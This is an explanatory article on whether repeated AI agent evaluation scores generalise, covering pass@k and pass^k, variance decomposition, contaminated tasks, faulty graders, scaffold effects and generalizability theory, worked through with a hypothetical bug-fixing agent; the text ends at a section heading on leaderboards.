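# Do repeated AI agent evaluations generalise? Contaminated tasks, faulty graders and unrealistic configurations

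## What a repeated agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It takes a request, runs commands or calls other software, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. An agent evaluation tests an agent on a collection of tasks and reports how many it completes, usually as a percentage. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these percentages influence decisions about release, funding and deployment, even though the benchmarks (published task collections) they come from have known limits.

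An agent that fixes a bug in one run may fail to fix the same bug in the next, so careful evaluators run every task several times and average the results. The average is more stable than the result of any single run, but it can still be a poor predictor of how the agent will do on other work, because some measurement errors recur in every run and averaging doesn't remove them.

A hypothetical company that sells accounting software is considering giving its customers' bug reports to a coding agent. Its engineers collect 100 bug-fixing tasks from the public history of open-source projects and run the agent ten times on each. The agent passes 700 of the 1,000 attempts, so the engineers report a 70% pass rate with a narrow error bar. But the managers wanted to know how many of the company's own bug reports the agent would fix.

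### One bug, from prompt to pass or fail

A task is one problem with fixed inputs and a rule for success. For example, one of the 100 tasks might be to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password blank, a bug taken from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The inputs are the bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. The rule is a set of tests that check that the login page now rejects an empty password and that whatever worked before still works.

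A trial is one attempt at the task. The harness, the infrastructure that runs the whole evaluation, starts a clean, isolated copy of the computing environment. The scaffold, the software around the model, then sends the model its instructions, the bug report and a list of tools. The model only produces text, so when that text contains a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This loop may take a few steps or thousands, and it ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

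The grader, which is whatever turns an attempt into a score, then runs the tests on the changed code and records a pass or a fail. If the agent says it has fixed the login page, that claim doesn't affect the result. The harness keeps a full record of the trial, called the transcript, which evaluators can read later to find out how the agent got its score.

An agent evaluation measures the model and the scaffold together, so a score reported for the model alone is incomplete. The scaffold's effect can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three openly available models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. Devstral-2, one of the models, solved 63.5% of the issues in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

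### Three ways to count passes

The company's 70% is a pass@1, the chance that a single trial succeeds, averaged over tasks. Two other measures use the same data. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and introduced the estimator now in common use. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k trials succeed. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, which are of little use if they handle the same request correctly only some of the time.

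If the agent passes c of n trials on a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Evaluators then average over tasks. Suppose the agent fixes the login page in 7 of 10 trials, and take k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three trials out of ten. Only one of them picks the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five of them pick three passes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

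Chen and colleagues show that estimates of pass@k are biased when they are computed directly from the success rate instead of by counting. With a success rate of 0.7, the direct calculation gives 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% for pass@3, and the equivalent calculation for pass^3 gives 0.7³ = 34.3%. The bias arises because this method amounts to drawing the three trials with replacement, so a single success or failure can count three times.

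A worse mistake is to apply the shortcut to the average of a whole suite. The company's 700 passes could come from very different agents:

| How the 700 passes arise | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes in 7 of 10 trials | 70% | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| 70 tasks always pass, 30 never do | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Retries would turn nearly all of the upper-row agent's failures into passes, but none of the lower-row agent's. Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in one scaffold, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Luck and the choice of task therefore both matter a good deal. Anthropic's statement that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0% holds for a task the agent has a middling chance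 of passing, but not for a suite in which many tasks always pass or always fail.

Which measure to use depends on what happens after a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success in one attempt, success with retries and consistency across attempts as three different questions. Pass@k assumes that someone can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of their code-writing model that solved 37.7% of their problems in one try. With 100 tries per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick a correct try, and 44.5% when they picked the try to which the model gave the highest average probability. A new customer ticket usually comes without a test for its fix, so pass@1 is the safer starting point for the company.

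### Errors that average out and errors that recur

Random error differs from trial to trial. Part of it arises because language models normally draw each next word at random from a range of likely ones. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their twelve configurations ten times over the 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs, and each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who ran the evaluation once could have reported any score between the best and the worst.

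Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical. Temperature controls how freely a model varies its choice of words, and at zero the model should in theory give the same answer every time, but the software that serves models introduces tiny variations in arithmetic and in how it groups requests. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. The setting also changed what the evaluation measured, as DeepSWE-preview's score in the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature zero. The models tested were well short of the strongest available, and the stronger ones were more consistent, so the exact spreads can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

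More trials shrink random error, because lucky and unlucky runs offset each other in the average. They don't reduce systematic error, which recurs from trial to trial. Suppose the tests for five of the company's tasks require a file name that the bug report never mentions. (Anthropic describes flaws of this kind in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.) An agent that repairs the bug but picks another name fails all fifty trials of those tasks. With a hundred trials per task, it fails all five hundred. The score stays up to five points too low, even as the error bar narrows.

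The share of flawed tasks can be much higher than five in a hundred. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Across 13 agents, the average pass^5 was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. This implies an average of under 2% on the flawed tasks, so they counted as failures for almost every agent.

Repeated trials can help expose some errors of this sort. According to Anthropic, when current models fail a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than a weak agent. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than forty times and inspected those with few or no successes. Repetition doesn't expose errors in the agent's favour, because ten passes out of ten look the same whether the agent worked out the fix, remembered it from its training data, or submitted a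 bad patch that weak tests let through.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the evaluators held fixed. If a language model does the grading, random variation in its verdicts averages out over trials, but a consistent bias toward long explanations does not. Graders can even agree perfectly and all be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) therefore separates the consistency of scoring from whether a score measures what it is meant to measure.

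### Internal, construct and external validity

Agent evaluators have borrowed vocabulary for this problem from psychologists and education researchers, who have long worried about it. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. On this account, validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a method, not of the method itself. The same 700 passes can therefore support one claim about the company's agent but not another.

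Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from his questioners. The tapping was real and repeatable, but a thousand more sums in front of the same questioners would have made the record more impressive without providing better evidence that Hans could do arithmetic.

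The terms internal and external validity go back to a 1957 article by Campbell and to Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity, which they called the "basic minimum", concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. Construct validity comes from psychological testing, in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), and Cook and Campbell grouped it with the other two in 1979. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives a perceived AI capability as an example.

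For the company the three come out roughly like this:

- **Internal validity:** does the 70% reflect the agent's own ability on these 100 tasks, under the conditions of the test?
- **Construct validity:** is passing these tests the same thing as "fixing bugs", or only the part of it that is easy to measure?
- **External validity:** would the result hold for other bugs, other code, other users and another configuration?

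The original terms fit agent evaluations only loosely. Campbell and Stanley wrote about treatments and their effects, whereas a typical agent evaluation produces a score without a treatment or control group. Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" for the step from score to capability and "external validity" for the step from capability to usefulness in the real world. Their internal validity includes much of what a psychologist would call construct validity, but the labels matter less than keeping the two steps separate.

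Contamination, meaning that the agent had access to answers the evaluation assumes it lacked, is normally listed as an internal threat, and so are faulty graders. Campbell and Stanley included changes in scorers among their internal threats. Both problems also affect generalisation, because a forecast for new tickets starts from the agent's ability on the old tasks, and a score that does not measure that ability cannot support the forecast. Suppose the model saw the published fixes for 20 of the 100 tasks during training and passed all 200 of those trials. The remaining 800 trials then contain 500 passes, or 62.5%. The customers' tickets have no published fixes, so 62.5% is the better starting point for them, assuming that the 20 leaked tasks were otherwise no easier than the rest. The forecast also depends on how closely the tickets resemble the tasks.

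Weak tests do similar damage by scoring wrong patches as passes, so a customer who installs such a patch still has the bug. When a company compares two agents, these flaws cancel out only if both agents benefit equally, which is hard to count on when the underlying models were trained on different data.

Whether a threat is internal or external can depend on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. If a benchmark is supposed to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a tight limit that cuts the agent off early is an internal problem because it makes the score a bad measure of that capacity. If the benchmark is explicitly about one model in one scaffold with one budget, the score is correct, and the limit becomes an external problem when someone applies the result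 to a different budget.

The same applies to the bug-fixing agent. Suppose the harness stopped every trial at 200,000 tokens. The claim "This model can fix 70% of such bugs" is then probably too pessimistic, because the agent may have been partway through a fix in some of the 300 failed trials. The cap doesn't undermine the narrower claim "With this scaffold and 200,000 tokens, the agent passes 70% of trials on these tasks". But the managers wanted to know how the agent would do on their own tickets, with the token budget they plan to use. If they plan to allow a million tokens per ticket, the cap makes the 70% a worse guide to that performance, whichever type of validity an auditor thinks it affects.

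## What more trials can and cannot reduce

The usual error bar for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent observations. The company's engineers used p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, and reported 70% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. But their 1,000 observations are ten trials of each of 100 tasks, so they aren't independent. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so another trial of the same task adds less information than a trial of a different one. For new tasks of the same kind, the correct interval is plus or minus 8.0 points.

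### Where the 8.0 comes from

Suppose each task has its own probability of success, p, which stays the same from trial to trial. The score then varies by chance for two reasons. The first is which tasks the engineers happened to pick from the larger pool of similar bugs. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p across that pool. The second is that the same task can pass on one trial and fail on another. A pass-or-fail trial has variance p(1 − p), which is zero if the task always passes or always fails and greatest, at 0.25, if it passes half the time. The within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the pool.

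Averaging R trials of a task divides the trial luck by R but leaves p where it was, so a task's average has variance B + W/R. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides the whole by N:

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N.

Miller (2024) derives this formula for language-model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Specialists in educational testing call this a one-facet design, where a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different. Here only the trial varies within a task, so the formula leaves out the effect of anything the engineers held fixed, such as the scaffold, however large that effect is.

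Suppose 60% of the tasks in the pool always pass, 20% never pass, and 20% pass half the time. The average p is 0.7. W is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and B is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16. With 100 tasks and ten trials each, the variance is (0.16 + 0.005)/100 = 0.00165. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or plus or minus 8.0 points.

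| Evaluation | Total trials | 95% interval for new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial each | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 trials each | 1,000 | ±8.0 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited trials | unlimited | ±7.8 |
| 132 tasks, 1 trial each | 132 | ±7.8 |
| 200 tasks, 5 trials each | 1,000 | ±5.7 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 trial each | 1,000 | ±2.8 |

The nine extra rounds of trials narrowed the company's margin of error by one point. Thirty-two extra tasks, run once each, would have narrowed it slightly more. The margin of plus or minus 2.8 that the engineers reported is for the evaluation in the bottom row, which they didn't run.

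The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), measures how alike two trials of the same task are. Here it is 0.16/0.21, or 0.76. Treating the trials as independent understates the variance by the design effect, a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation, which is 7.9 here. The company's 1,000 trials therefore provide about as much information about performance on new tasks as 127 independent ones. The engineers can avoid the mistake without special software by averaging the ten trials of each task and then computing the standard error from the 100 averages.

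The formula also sets a limit on what repetition can gain. Going from one trial per task to infinitely many divides the variance by at most

ceiling = (B + W) / B = 1 + W/B.

For the company, this variance ratio is 1.31. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 13%, from 9.0 points to 7.8. Ten trials achieve most of that reduction.

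### How high the ceiling is in practice

In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then W is twice B, the ceiling is 3, and running each question four times instead of once halves the variance. The ceiling can be much lower in real evaluations. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with automatic tests. They ran each problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34, and the range was from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow an interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Under a given prompt, models passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 80% of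 the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

Pooling the runs made the intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. When Zhou and colleagues simulated data resembling three of their models, the pooled 95% intervals contained the true value only 60% to 72% of the time. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level, including those among the top three models, which scored from 84.0% to 86.7%.

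These figures come from one benchmark at a single temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use. A higher temperature would probably raise W and therefore the ceiling. The models wrote each program in a single turn, without tools or feedback, so evaluators need to measure agents separately.

Bjarnason and colleagues have the largest set of repeated agent trials discussed here, 60,000 in total. They found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs of the same configuration. They don't report B and W, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in its better scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. For a single run of a fixed set of 500 tasks, the variance is W/500, so W is about 500 × 0.011², or 0.06. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result at that score is 0.635 × 0.365, or 0.23, which leaves about 0.17 for B and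 gives a ceiling of about 1.35. That is almost exactly the median in Zhou and colleagues' data. The same calculation for the model's other scaffold gives a ceiling near 2. Neither estimate is accurate to two decimal places, because ten runs give only a rough measure of the standard deviation.

The ceiling can be much higher on hard tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that require tools. The ceiling is the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation, which ranged from 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest level to 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest, giving ceilings of about 1.3 and 3.3. At the higher ceiling, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 45%, but that estimate comes from only 26 questions, of which GPT-4o got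 6.6% right on average. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can find and combine facts from several documents, eight configurations had ceilings between 1.4 and 2.0. A language model graded the answers in both benchmarks, so W also includes any randomness in its grading.

The intraclass correlation is useful for deciding how many trials to run but much less useful for choosing an agent, because it depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as a sign of quality, arguing that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also rises. This is hard to accept. An agent that passed every task 95% of the time would have a correlation of zero, because its pass rate wouldn't vary between tasks. An agent that always passed 70 of 100 tasks and always failed the rest would have a correlation of 1, despite its lower accuracy.

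Evaluators can't get round the ceiling by lowering the temperature either. Doing so changes the agent's behaviour, and it can move variance from W into B, which repeated trials can't reduce. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each of those chances rounds to 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the variance of a single run is unchanged and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces it.

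### Buying tasks or buying trials

If the number of trials is the only constraint, the best plan is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 trials when B is five times W. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

New tasks are not free, however. Someone has to find a suitable bug, build an environment for it, and check that the tests are sound. Zhou and colleagues include this cost and find that the best number of trials per task is

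R* = √( (W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of a trial) ).

With the company's variances, about four trials per task are best if preparing a task costs as much as 50 trials. Ten would be best only if a task cost as much as 320 trials. That ratio may be plausible for short programming exercises, where a trial costs next to nothing, but it is less plausible for agents, which are expensive to run. Bjarnason and colleagues used more than 400,000 tokens per trial on average. Zhou and colleagues call the formula illustrative because real costs vary from task to task. Using slightly more or fewer trials than the optimum does little harm, since the variance changes slowly around it.

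Extra tasks help less if they resemble each other. The formula assumes the engineers picked each task independently, but bugs from the same open-source project share its code and conventions. An agent that does badly on one of them may do badly on all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between tasks in the same group to the variance. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

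Suppose the company's 100 tasks come from 20 projects, five from each, and the success rates of tasks in the same project have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation multiplies B by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and the interval grows from plus or minus 8.0 to plus or minus 11.7. Using tasks from more projects would narrow the interval, but running ten more trials per task would barely change it.

### Errors that no sample size removes

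Everything so far concerns the spread of the score around its long-run average. That average can itself be wrong. Let b be the systematic error, the gap between the score the evaluation would settle on with unlimited tasks and trials and the quantity the evaluators want to know. The expected squared error of the reported score is then

b² + (B + W/R) / N.

Neither R nor N appears in b², so enlarging the evaluation doesn't reduce the error from a fault that all tasks and trials share, or from one that affects a fixed share of the pool. In the earlier example, leaked fixes raised the score from 62.5% to 70%, so b is 7.5 points if leaks are equally common throughout the public history. The typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 8.5 points with the company's 100 tasks. With 1,000 tasks from the same source and ten trials of each, it falls only to 7.6 points. The interval shrinks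 to plus or minus 2.5 points around a score that is still near 70%, so it no longer includes the correct value of 62.5%.

Adding tasks from other sources can dilute some faults of this kind. For example, adding 100 equally hard tasks from the company's private bug tracker, none of them leaked, would halve b. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends diverse test items because they reduce the risk that shared quirks will affect the result. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that many of its practices apply to them. Diverse tasks don't help with a fault in the harness, because it affects every task.

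Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own study. LeetCode's hidden tests aren't exhaustive, so a wrong program can pass. Their variance model has no term for this, and they had no stronger tests to estimate how often it happened. Their intervals are much better than pooled ones, but they are valid only for the chance of passing LeetCode's tests.

### When repetition earns its cost

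Repeated trials are far more useful for comparing two similar agents than for scoring one. If both agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, which removes the difficulty they share. B then reflects only the extent to which different tasks are hard for the two agents.

Suppose the company wants to know whether an update has improved its agent. Each version has a within-task variance of 0.05, and the difference between their success rates has a variance of only 0.01 across tasks. With R trials per task, the variance of the measured difference is (0.01 + 0.10/R)/100, because both versions' results vary between trials. One trial per task gives an interval of plus or minus 6.5 points. Ten trials narrow it to 2.8, enough to detect a four-point improvement that one trial per task would have missed. The ceiling on how much extra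 trials can reduce the variance is a factor of 11 for this comparison, instead of 1.31.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers was typically greater than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each answer once must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to tell them apart. Pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain was even larger for checkpoints of a model in training, which closely resemble each other.

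But on CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, the choice of questions mattered more than run noise at a temperature of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also paired their comparisons and ran every problem five times, and still could not separate most models ranked next to each other. Their models ran at a low temperature, so there was less run noise to remove. The models also came from several developers, so they differed more in which problems were hard for them, and there were only 99 problems to compare them on. The case for running many trials is strongest when comparing two versions of one agent.

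Evaluators who care about consistency have no alternative to repetition. Estimating pass^5 by counting, for instance, takes at least five trials per task.

Evaluators also need repeated trials to estimate B and W separately. With one trial per task, the results of an agent that passes 70% of the time have a variance of 0.21, whether it has a 70% chance of passing each task or always passes the same 70% of tasks. A single run of many tasks is enough to calculate the interval for new tasks, but calculating the ceiling requires separate values for B and W. To estimate W, an evaluator computes R/(R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂) for each task, where p̂ is the share of its trials that passed, and averages the results. B is the variance of p̂ across tasks minus W/R. Zhou and colleagues conclude that two or three runs are enough, but the estimates are coarse. On problems held back for checking, estimates of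 the ceiling from pilots of that size were off by about 0.2 to 0.3 on average, when the typical ceiling was only 1.34 and the minimum was 1. Evaluators can still use a pilot to tell whether the ceiling is closer to 1.3 or 3, which is usually enough to decide the budget.

Subtracting W/R matters when trials are few. Mustahsan and colleagues don't subtract it, so their estimate of B includes some of the random variation between trials, and their intraclass correlation is too high. This probably explains much of the decline they report in GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest GAIA questions, from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. They cite the decline as a reason to run at least 32 trials on such tasks, but an estimator that subtracts W/R would need fewer.

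### When the task set is the target

The intervals so far for a single agent's score treat the 100 tasks as a sample, but sometimes those tasks are the only ones of interest. If the company keeps a list of 100 old bugs that must never return and wants to know how reliably the agent fixes those, there is no sampling error from the choice of tasks, so B drops out. The variance is then W/(NR) = 0.05/1,000, and the interval is plus or minus 1.4 points. More trials can narrow it toward zero. The pooled figure of 2.8 points is wrong here too, this time because it is too wide.

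*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, one model did better on the test, but there is no good evidence that it would also do better on similar questions.

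Wang gives two cases where the fixed set of questions is the real target: a driving-theory test with published questions, and famous unsolved problems, where a single success would be enough. Most benchmarks are different, because people use them to judge an ability that extends beyond the questions. Wang therefore objects to the intervals published with Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, because those intervals reflect only the variation between runs of the same tasks.

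For the median noise level they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference between two agents, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These run counts are suitable for comparing two agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but they don't account for the choice of those issues. An agent that wins after 36 runs could still lose on another 500 issues from the same source.

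The company's managers asked about their own customers' bug reports, and the plus or minus 1.4 doesn't apply to those. The plus or minus 8.0 is more relevant, but it covers new tasks drawn the way the engineers drew the first 100, from the public history of open-source projects, which included none of the customers' tickets.

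## Stating the claim and choosing what to vary

An evaluation should start with the claim it is supposed to support, because most design choices follow from that claim. The company's engineers collected their tasks before anyone had written down what the managers needed to know, so they carefully calculated an interval for performance on the wrong bugs.

A bad version of the company's claim is "The agent fixes 70% of bugs." It leaves open whose bugs, in how many attempts, and with which tools. A better version is longer:

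> Our agent will fix at least 60% of the bug tickets that customers file next quarter, with one attempt per ticket. "Our agent" means this version of the model in our scaffold, with access to files and a terminal, no internet access, and a budget of one million tokens. A ticket counts as fixed if the patch passes the tests our engineers wrote for it.

"One attempt" makes pass@1 the right measure. "Bug reports that customers file" means the tasks should come from customers' tickets, in the customers' own words. The second sentence gives the settings for the harness. The managers chose 60% because they think that below that rate, checking the agent's patches would cost more than the agent saves. The threshold also makes the claim easier to disprove than "The agent is good at fixing bugs."

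### A model or a system

The company's claim is about a system, a model together with its scaffold. "Model A is better than model B at fixing bugs" is a claim about models, and it needs similar rewording: "Averaged over the kinds of scaffold we might build, model A fixes more of our customers' bugs than model B."

Suppose model A does well partly because it suits the company's current scaffold. If the company plans to deploy that model with that scaffold, the advantage should count in the result. If the claim is about models in general, the advantage is a source of error, because it could disappear when the engineers rewrite the scaffold. A company that picks a model from a public leaderboard and uses it in its own scaffold is relying on a claim about models, even though every score on the leaderboard is for a model combined with a particular scaffold.

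Some evaluations can't support a claim about models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which tests whether an agent can collect clean records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself, so the model had almost nothing to decide. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents built on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest either leaving those decisions to the model or reporting the score as the whole system's rather than the model's. Relabelling the score is enough for a buyer who will deploy the same scaffold, provided that the grader is sound.

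### A ranking or a success rate

A claim can be about the order of models ("A beats B") or the level of a score ("at least 60%"). If a clumsy scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same, but an agent that should have cleared the company's threshold may miss it. Similarly, an easy set of tasks raises every score but doesn't change the order, as long as all the models attempt the same tasks.

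Rankings therefore need less evidence than success rates do. But the company can't decide whether to deploy an agent from its ranking alone, because the best of four agents may still fix too few bugs to be worth having.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have a method, generalizability theory, for working out which conditions to vary for a given claim. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan later wrote a textbook on it, *Generalizability Theory* (2001). Unlike older test theory, which treats error as a single quantity, generalizability theory separates error by source, so an investigator can see which part to reduce.

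*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with an invented writing test in which students answer several essay prompts and several raters score each essay. The students are the object of measurement, because the test is meant to distinguish between them, and the prompts and raters are the facets. An interaction is a departure from a common pattern. For example, students and prompts interact when a prompt is hard for some students and easy for others, rather than hard for everyone, and this can change which student scores highest.

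The theory's main summary of a ranking is the generalizability coefficient:

coefficient = signal / (signal + error).

The signal is the variance between students' long-run averages over all the prompts and raters the investigator would accept. The error is the variance from everything that could change the students' relative standing. In Brennan's example, with three prompts and two raters, the signal is 0.25 and the error is 0.09. Of that error, 0.05 comes from the interaction between students and prompts, 0.02 from the interaction between students and raters, and 0.02 from everything else. The coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

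Now suppose another investigator takes the same data but will only ever use those three prompts. A student's knack for these prompts no longer counts as error, so the 0.05 moves from the error to the signal, and the coefficient rises to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. It rises only because the second investigator is making a narrower claim, one that doesn't extend to other prompts. In the theory's terms, the first investigator treated prompts as a random facet, a sample from a larger pool, and the second treated them as fixed.

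At least one facet has to be random. If an investigator fixes all of them, every error variance is zero by definition, and Brennan notes that no measurement procedure is that precise. An evaluator who repeats the same tasks in the same scaffold has fixed every facet except the trial.

The levels of a random facet must also be interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this to prompt wording. Different wordings count as samples of one facet only if they measure the same construct, which means holding constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method. By that standard, the company could treat a reworded bug report as another sample, but not a version that also named the faulty file, because that would be a different and easier task.

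Brennan divides the work into two stages. A generalizability study estimates the variances from a first round of data. A decision study then uses them to project the coefficient for other designs, before anyone runs more tests.

### Which error each facet reduces

For ranking models over tasks and scaffolds, the coefficient is

M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s)),

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds, and every model attempts every task in every scaffold.

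- M is the signal: the variance between models' average success rates over all the tasks and scaffolds that the claim covers.
- MT is the interaction of models with tasks. Some models are unusually good at particular bugs, and more tasks average this out.
- MS is the interaction of models with scaffolds. Only more scaffolds reduce it, because t doesn't appear in that term.
- E is everything left over, including the luck of single trials and the quirks of particular combinations of model, task and scaffold. More tasks or more scaffolds reduce all of it, and more trials reduce the part that is luck.

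If the claim extends to different kinds of work, benchmarks become a facet too. With b benchmarks and t tasks from each, the error is

MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(b × s) + MT/(b × t) + E/(b × t × s).

MB is the tendency of some models to do well on particular benchmarks, and MBS is the part of a model's fit with a scaffold that varies by benchmark. Adding benchmarks reduces every term except MS/s.

Suppose the company wants to rank several models for use in scaffolds it hasn't built yet, and a pilot gives M = 0.010, MT = 0.04, MS = 0.005 and E = 0.06 (invented numbers). The second row of the table assumes that E is entirely luck, to favour extra trials as much as possible.

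| Design | Trials per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.63 |
| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold, 10 trials of each | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 scaffold | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.72 |
| 100 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 200 | 0.76 |

Running ten times as many tasks raises the coefficient by less than 0.04, while adding a second scaffold raises it by 0.13. Even halving the number of tasks to make room for the second scaffold gives a higher coefficient than running 1,000 tasks in the first alone. If the models' averages and the errors are both normally distributed, an evaluation with a coefficient of 0.63 puts a random pair of models in the right order about 79% of the time, and one with a coefficient of 0.76 does so about 84% of the time.

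If the company has settled on its scaffold, MS counts as part of the signal, and the first design in the table has a coefficient of 0.015/0.016, or 0.94. The same 100 trials per model are then good evidence about which system to deploy, even though they are mediocre evidence about which model is better.

A success rate needs extra error terms, because differences in average task difficulty and average scaffold quality no longer cancel. If average scaffold quality also has a variance of 0.005, a success rate measured in one scaffold would have a margin of about 20 percentage points either way as an estimate for other scaffolds, however many tasks the engineers ran. The company's written claim avoids this error by naming the scaffold.

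### What the leaderboards can support

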